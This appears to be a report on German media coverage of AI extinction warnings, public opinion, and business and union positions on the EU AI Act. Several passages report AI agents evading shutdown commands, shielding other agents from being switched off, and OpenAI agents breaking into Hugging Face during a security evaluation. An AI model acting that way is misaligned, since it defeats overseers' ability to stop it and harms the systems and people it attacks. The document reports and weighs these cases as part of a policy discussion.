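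Commercial motives are a good reason to check what companies say, but they do not make it false. They also do not explain Coxon well, since he gave up his job and accused his employer. The charge only partly fits the share prospectus. Companies that offer shares must tell investors about serious risks and may face lawsuits if they leave one out. This makes a prospectus a poor place for advertising, but it also gives lawyers a strong reason to list even remote dangers, so a prospectus is not a forecast.

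The other charge, made by Grittmann and colleagues, is that talk of machines seizing power distracts from the power that some people already hold over others through AI. The German press covered many examples in 2023. In January, the taz reported that workers in poorer countries labelled sexist and violent texts for OpenAI for two dollars an hour. Other articles dealt with biased hiring software, job losses and the water and electricity that AI consumes. None of these problems depends on a future superintelligence, and laws could address them now.

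There is little evidence that coverage of extinction crowds out coverage of present harms. Grittmann and colleagues found that some articles covered both extinction and social justice. Their study does not measure whether present harms received less space after the extinction warnings than before, so it cannot show displacement. Company news, which made up almost a quarter of all articles, is at least as likely to have taken space from present harms.

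Supporters of the warnings point to what AI systems have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and Amodei cited the attack as one reason for slowing down. *Panikmache oder echte Gefahr?* (2026) asked whether the companies' warnings were justified or just marketing, and the security expert Dennis-Kenji Kipker thought Amodei's warnings were justified.

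Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, makes the fullest argument about how humans could lose control of AI. He expects this to happen gradually, as people hand decisions to systems whose individual outputs nobody checks any more and which act on the internet with their own tools. In experiments, AI agents have already evaded shutdown commands and protected other agents from being switched off. The damage stays small while agents have little access and grows as people give them more. Hagendorff calls the Hugging Face attack an example of this, not an outlier.

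The argument is weakest where it moves from such incidents to extinction. An agent that hacks a website to complete its task has done harm, but that isn't evidence that it could kill everyone or would try to. Hagendorff himself thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. He dismisses the 10% estimate as false precision because no method or data would lead to such a figure. A percentage in a headline is therefore only one person's belief, and the actual risk may be high or low, since nobody can measure it.

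The danger Hagendorff describes is closer to the critics' concerns than the usual contrast between present and future harms suggests, because opponents of automated hiring also complain about decisions that nobody checks. He is sceptical of Amodei's plan because it calls for the United States to extend its lead over China, and he thinks an arms race is hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown. He adds that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense. The country therefore trains hardly anyone who could test models independently, and journalists have few specialists to consult about new warnings.

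### Did the coverage change opinion?

Media coverage most plausibly influenced whether Germans had heard of ChatGPT at all. MeMo:KI surveyed Germans about the chatbot in January and March 2023, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT* reports that about a quarter knew of it at the beginning of the year and 46% in March. Only a tenth had used it, so most of those who knew of it had learned about it secondhand. The leading outlets were publishing about five times as many articles on AI as in the year before, which very likely contributed. But people also heard about ChatGPT from colleagues, teachers and social media, and the survey figures do not separate these sources.

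Worry is harder to explain. Coverage and concern both seem to have risen in 2026, but the Hugging Face attack may explain both, since it gave journalists a story and the public a reason for concern. Most people must have learned of the attack from the media, directly or second-hand, so in that sense the media did pass the worry on. That does not show that dramatic headlines made people more afraid than a sober report of the same facts would have.

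Public opinion may also influence coverage, because editors publish what their audience already cares about. News organisations commissioned the September surveys on a pause and on AI and democracy, and the results became news.

The timing of changes in public opinion does not show whether press coverage caused them. Bitkom's surveys found that attitudes to AI had cooled slightly by the spring of 2026, months before Coxon resigned. In mid-2024, between the two waves of warnings, a survey by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions found growing pessimism about ChatGPT in Germany, the United States and Britain, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. German newspapers alone are unlikely to have caused a trend common to all three countries.

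Media influence probably also varies with the subject. Kieslich and colleagues expect it to be strongest where people have little contact with a new technology. Germans had little contact with ChatGPT in January 2023, but by 2026 most had tried AI and could judge its everyday mistakes from experience. They can't judge the risk of extinction that way, so they still depend on what others tell them about it.

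YouGov began its survey on a pause on 11 September 2026, two days after the first German headlines about Coxon. Majorities among the supporters of all the main parties favoured a pause, from 61% for the AfD to 72% for the Greens. YouGov asked each person only once, so it is unknown how many had held that view a week earlier. Finding out whether coverage changed minds would have required interviewing the same people before and after a wave of warnings and recording what they had read or watched, or giving randomly chosen groups different articles and comparing their answers.

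## What do business associations and trade unions want from the AI Act?

Business associations mostly want fewer duties under the AI Act and more time to prepare for them. The TÜV-Verband wants more outside testing, and the unions want stricter rules for AI at work. Nearly all of them complain that companies still can't tell exactly what the law requires. Business groups conclude that the duties should be delayed or reduced, while the unions would rather simplify them and apply them to more workplaces.

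### Bitkom between lighter rules and more safety

The hardest dispute in the 2023 negotiations was over models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. Germany, France and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, because they feared that such duties would hurt Europe's few developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament largely won. Interests within the digital industry differ, because documenting a model costs its developer money, but a company that builds hiring software on someone else's model needs that documentation to meet its own duties.

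Most Bitkom members probably build on other companies' models. Of its more than 2,300 member companies, 82% are headquartered in Germany and 7% in the United States (Pawelczyk 2026, *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*). These shares count a start-up and a global technology group as one member each, so they are weak evidence of who has the most influence.

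After the Act passed, Bitkom turned to how Germany would apply it. In *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), it called for a quick implementing law, innovation-friendly rules and data protection that permits AI training and use across the economy. It put the potential of generative AI at €330 billion in gross value added if half of companies used AI. By September 2026, 57% did, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), though adoption alone doesn't show that the economic gains have been realised.

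Marvin Pawelczyk, who works on AI policy at Bitkom, told the Bundestag in March 2026 what Bitkom wanted from the implementing law. Bitkom worried about the patchwork of 16 states and about companies that sell the same software in several sectors. A bank's regulator and a state authority could each demand documents from such a company and reach different conclusions. Bitkom therefore wanted one authority to take the lead in each case, and a formal procedure for choosing it. It also wanted the law to rule out "gold-plating", meaning a stricter reading of EU rules than other member states apply. Pawelczyk cited Germany's experience with data protection as a warning.

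Under the bill, a BaFin order to withdraw an AI system took effect even while the company challenged it in court. Bitkom wanted to limit this to real and immediate risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which would have weakened enforcement. A mistaken order could seriously harm a bank that depends on the system before a judge corrects it. But a faulty credit system could go on rejecting customers for years if its maker only had to sue to keep it running.

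Bitkom wants the state to do more on frontier AI. Its paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) warned in June that the government knows too little about what these models can do, and pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's executive board, wanted the new German AI security institute to have a research mandate separate from existing bodies. The present arrangement at two agencies hardly provides that.

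In July, Bitkom (2026) published a paper on preparing for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It cited the forecasting platform Metaculus, where users' median estimate gave an even chance of such AI by early 2033. It also cautioned that self-interest may distort the predictions of leading figures in AI, although they know the current state of research best.

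Ralf Wintergerst attacked "theoretical alarmism" in November, but he did not dismiss the danger. In the same statement, *manage it* reported, he called the public's fear of extinction a reason to act and described international cooperation as decisive. Bitkom can support both safety research and lighter regulation without much conflict, because taxpayers would fund the institute, while Bitkom's members pay to comply with the Act.

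### What companies report

Bitkom supports its case for lighter rules with a survey in which 93% of companies rated the effort of implementing the Act as rather high or very high. Pawelczyk's statement gives neither the number of companies nor the full question. The rating also doesn't show whether companies think the effort is worthwhile. Since the high-risk duties had not started, many respondents must have been judging work they expected rather than work they had done.

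Companies also worry about AI itself. According to Bitkom, 83% saw it as an opportunity for their own business in 2025, up from 68% in 2023, while 14% saw it more as a risk. Yet 23% feared that AI endangered their company's existence, and that share rose to one in three by September 2026. Many of these firms presumably fear competitors who use AI better, or customers who no longer need them. Lighter rules would help these firms only if the rules are what holds them back.

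### Delay, simpler duties and machinery

In *KI. Macht. Zukunft* (2025), adopted a week after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, the DIHK asked that new duties start only once the official guidance and technical standards are out and companies have had enough time to adapt. Its argument is practical, since a company that has to design a product before the standard exists may guess wrong and have to redo the work. The Omnibus has since given companies much of that time. But making this a general rule would give companies that dislike a law less reason to finish the technical standards, which industry experts help write.

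The DIHK also wants simpler duties, which would reduce companies' work permanently. It wants documentation cut to a minimum and the AI Act aligned with data protection law, so that companies don't have to send the same information to several authorities. It also asks for checklists that show small firms how to use common AI tools legally. In the DIHK's 2025 survey on digitalisation, companies named complexity, time and money as their biggest obstacles, though the survey covered digital projects in general. In April 2026, the DIHK called the supervision rules in the German implementing bill partly opaque (DIHK, 2026).

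The DIHK wants AI models from outside the EU to be safe, transparent and reliable, and wants users to be able to judge their risks, so the chambers are not asking for fewer rules for everyone. Duties on developers can save work for small firms that buy all their AI.

Employers also wanted to drop the duty to train staff in using AI. The Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) argued that support for education would do more than a legal duty, and that employers would still need competent people to oversee high-risk systems. The DGB wanted to keep the duty, arguing that employees cannot supervise a system they do not understand. The Omnibus kept a weaker version of the duty.

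Exempting machinery has a different justification. The maker of a welding robot already has to assess the robot's dangers under machinery law, and the AI Act would have added a second set of requirements if the controls used AI. The VDMA, the association of machine builders, shares the BDI's concern about such overlap, and the Omnibus has largely removed it for machinery. The DGB had opposed exemptions for whole industries, arguing that each one weakens the law and gives some companies an advantage. How far that objection applies to machinery depends on the rules the Commission now has to write. If they are equivalent to the AI Act's, as the Omnibus requires, workers near the robot will get much the same protection, but later.

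### Should outsiders test frontier models before release?

On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of frontier models before they go on the market. Developers currently don't need outside approval to release a model. Under the proposal, authorities could run the tests themselves or assign them to independent organisations. Bringing in testers only during development would not be enough, according to *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). This makes sense, since a developer can still change a model after an early test.

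The association's white paper on frontier AI, written with the TÜV companies' AI laboratory, calls for such tests, stronger testing expertise within Germany, and internationally binding safety rules. Without those rules, a developer could release a model elsewhere first. The association also wants more resources for the AI Office and the German safety institute.

The TÜV companies' certification programme, which begins regular operation in 2027, is voluntary and covers AI systems in a particular use, not the models underneath them. The TÜV-Verband announced that the pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector. A certificate for a care adviser's software could show that it meets certain standards in that job, but not that the underlying model is useless to hackers. A test of the model would not establish that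 the software gives good advice about nursing care.

The association's members would earn money from compulsory tests. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, is also chief executive of TÜV NORD, one of the companies that could do them. TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), in Germany's lobby register, describes the association's work on the Omnibus as representing the testing bodies' point of view. The association's aims include practical procedures for approving these bodies. Bitkom also wants them approved faster, because companies that need an outside test could otherwise have to wait.

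During the 2023 negotiations on the AI Act, TÜV-Verband wanted compulsory certification for all high-risk systems. Its *Stellungnahme zu AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen* (2023) argued that only an independent test can exclude a provider's conflict of interest. It added that testers usually need access to all the necessary data, including source code and training data.

Providers have a conflict of interest, but so does a tester they choose and pay, since a lenient tester may get more orders. The 2026 proposal deals with this better because an authority could do the test or commission it, though much would depend on details such as who picks the tester and who sets the fee. Whoever does the test, there is no fixed limit against which to measure the risk that humans lose control of a model, as there is for a car's brakes.

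In October the association repeated its demand when it presented a study with the BSI on AI agents in companies. According to TÜV-Verband's *KI-Agenten* (2026), 84% feared wrong decisions based on false information. This is a good reason to check agents where companies use them, but a weaker one for testing every frontier model before release.

### What the unions wanted and what they got

During the negotiations, the DGB demanded that AI systems affecting employees count as high-risk in principle. It also supported strict transparency duties for providers. Speaking for the DGB in the Bundestag, Suchy argued that works councils and employers can't estimate how a system will affect jobs unless they know how it works.

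The unions won a good part of this. The final Act treats employment as a sensitive area, including hiring, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and task allocation based on a person's behaviour or traits. It also bans systems that use biometric data to work out whether someone belongs to a union. The DGB cared most about an opening clause that lets member states keep or pass rules more favourable to workers and encourage collective agreements that go further. DGB's *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2024) welcomed the compromise and asked the government to use the clause to create a German legal framework for "good work" with AI.

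The DGB was less happy with the copyright rules. Developers only have to publish a summary of their training data, which the DGB thought too vague for authors to enforce their rights. It wanted a detailed and constantly updated list. This matters particularly to ver.di, whose members include journalists.

By 2026 the DGB had become more critical of the high-risk rules. Even in a sensitive area such as employment, a system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. In 2024 the DGB had called the criteria for this exemption a step forward that still needed examination. Its *Stellungnahme zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2026), written on behalf of its member unions, including IG Metall and ver.di, calls the test unsuitable for the workplace and proposes abolishing it. The DGB argues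 that a system's risk depends on how an employer sets it up. Software that plans shifts can be harmless in one company and track the slowest workers in another. The DGB therefore wants a compulsory impact assessment in each workplace. The drawback is that companies would have to examine many harmless programs to find the harmful ones.

The DGB also opposed three parts of the Commission's Omnibus proposal:

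- It rejected an open-ended delay of the high-risk duties. The Commission had tied their start to a later decision of its own, though with latest possible dates. The final law fixed those dates, so the unions have certainty but also a long wait.
- It opposed relief for companies with up to 750 employees, arguing that only truly small firms need special help. The relief passed.
- It wanted providers to keep registering systems that they themselves had judged not to be high-risk. Without a register, authorities could not see which industries use the exception unusually often.

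The DGB had requested a framework for good work, which Germany's implementing law does not provide. In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), the DGB again called for new rules, including on co-determination, but conceded that reliable studies of how AI affects employees are rare. That makes it hard to know which gaps in the existing rules do the most harm.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

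Suppose that in 2028 a company with 300 employees and a works council wants to buy a newly released program that reads applications and ranks the applicants. The provider might argue that the program only prepares a decision for a human to make, which can exempt it from the high-risk duties. But the program ranks applicants by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. This is profiling, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A program that only deletes duplicate applications would probably be exempt.

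Before using the software, the company must inform the works council and the employees whom the software will assess, such as those applying for an internal vacancy. It must also tell outside applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in the decision. These duties to inform do not give anyone a veto. The Act also does not require most private employers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because that duty mainly covers public bodies and companies that provide public services. Data protection law may still require a separate assessment.

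The works council has much stronger rights under German law. The employer must inform and consult it while still planning to use AI. A company needs the council's agreement on its criteria for selecting applicants, and since 2021 the law has made clear that this also applies when AI helps to draw them up. The program is likely to log how the recruiters work, so the council also has a say over it as monitoring technology. The council could insist that a recruiter read every application that the program ranks low, or that the company delete the logs after a month. A dispute would go to the conciliation committee.

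Once the software is running, an employer of this size still needs the council's consent for each new hire. The council may refuse only for reasons listed in the law, such as a breach of the agreed selection criteria. If it refuses, the employer can ask a labour court to override the decision.

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination can ask the company to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation may provide evidence for a lawsuit. The applicant can also complain to the Federal Network Agency.

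The Act therefore adds little for works councils, as the DGB itself noted in 2024. BDA (2026) concludes that the duty to inform employees and works councils is double regulation and should be abolished, since an EU directive on informing and consulting employees already covers the subject. But that directive works through employees' representatives, and many smaller companies have no works council. Without the duty, their staff would lose their right to be informed directly, which German works council law does not replace.

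The main demands compare as follows:

| Group | Delay | Independent testing | Workplace rules | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | Quick German implementing law (2025) | Faster approval of testing bodies | – | State institute to study frontier models |
| DIHK | No duties before guidance and standards exist | – | More AI skills in schools and vocational training | Safe and transparent models, including those from outside the EU |
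| BDI and BDA | – | No overlapping rules for products (BDI) | No separate duties to train or inform staff (BDA) | – |
| TÜV-Verband | No further weakening of the Act | Compulsory for frontier models before release | – | Binding international safety rules |
| DGB, with ver.di and IG Metall | No open-ended delay | Impact assessments in each workplace | Simpler high-risk test and stronger German rules | Detailed lists of training data |
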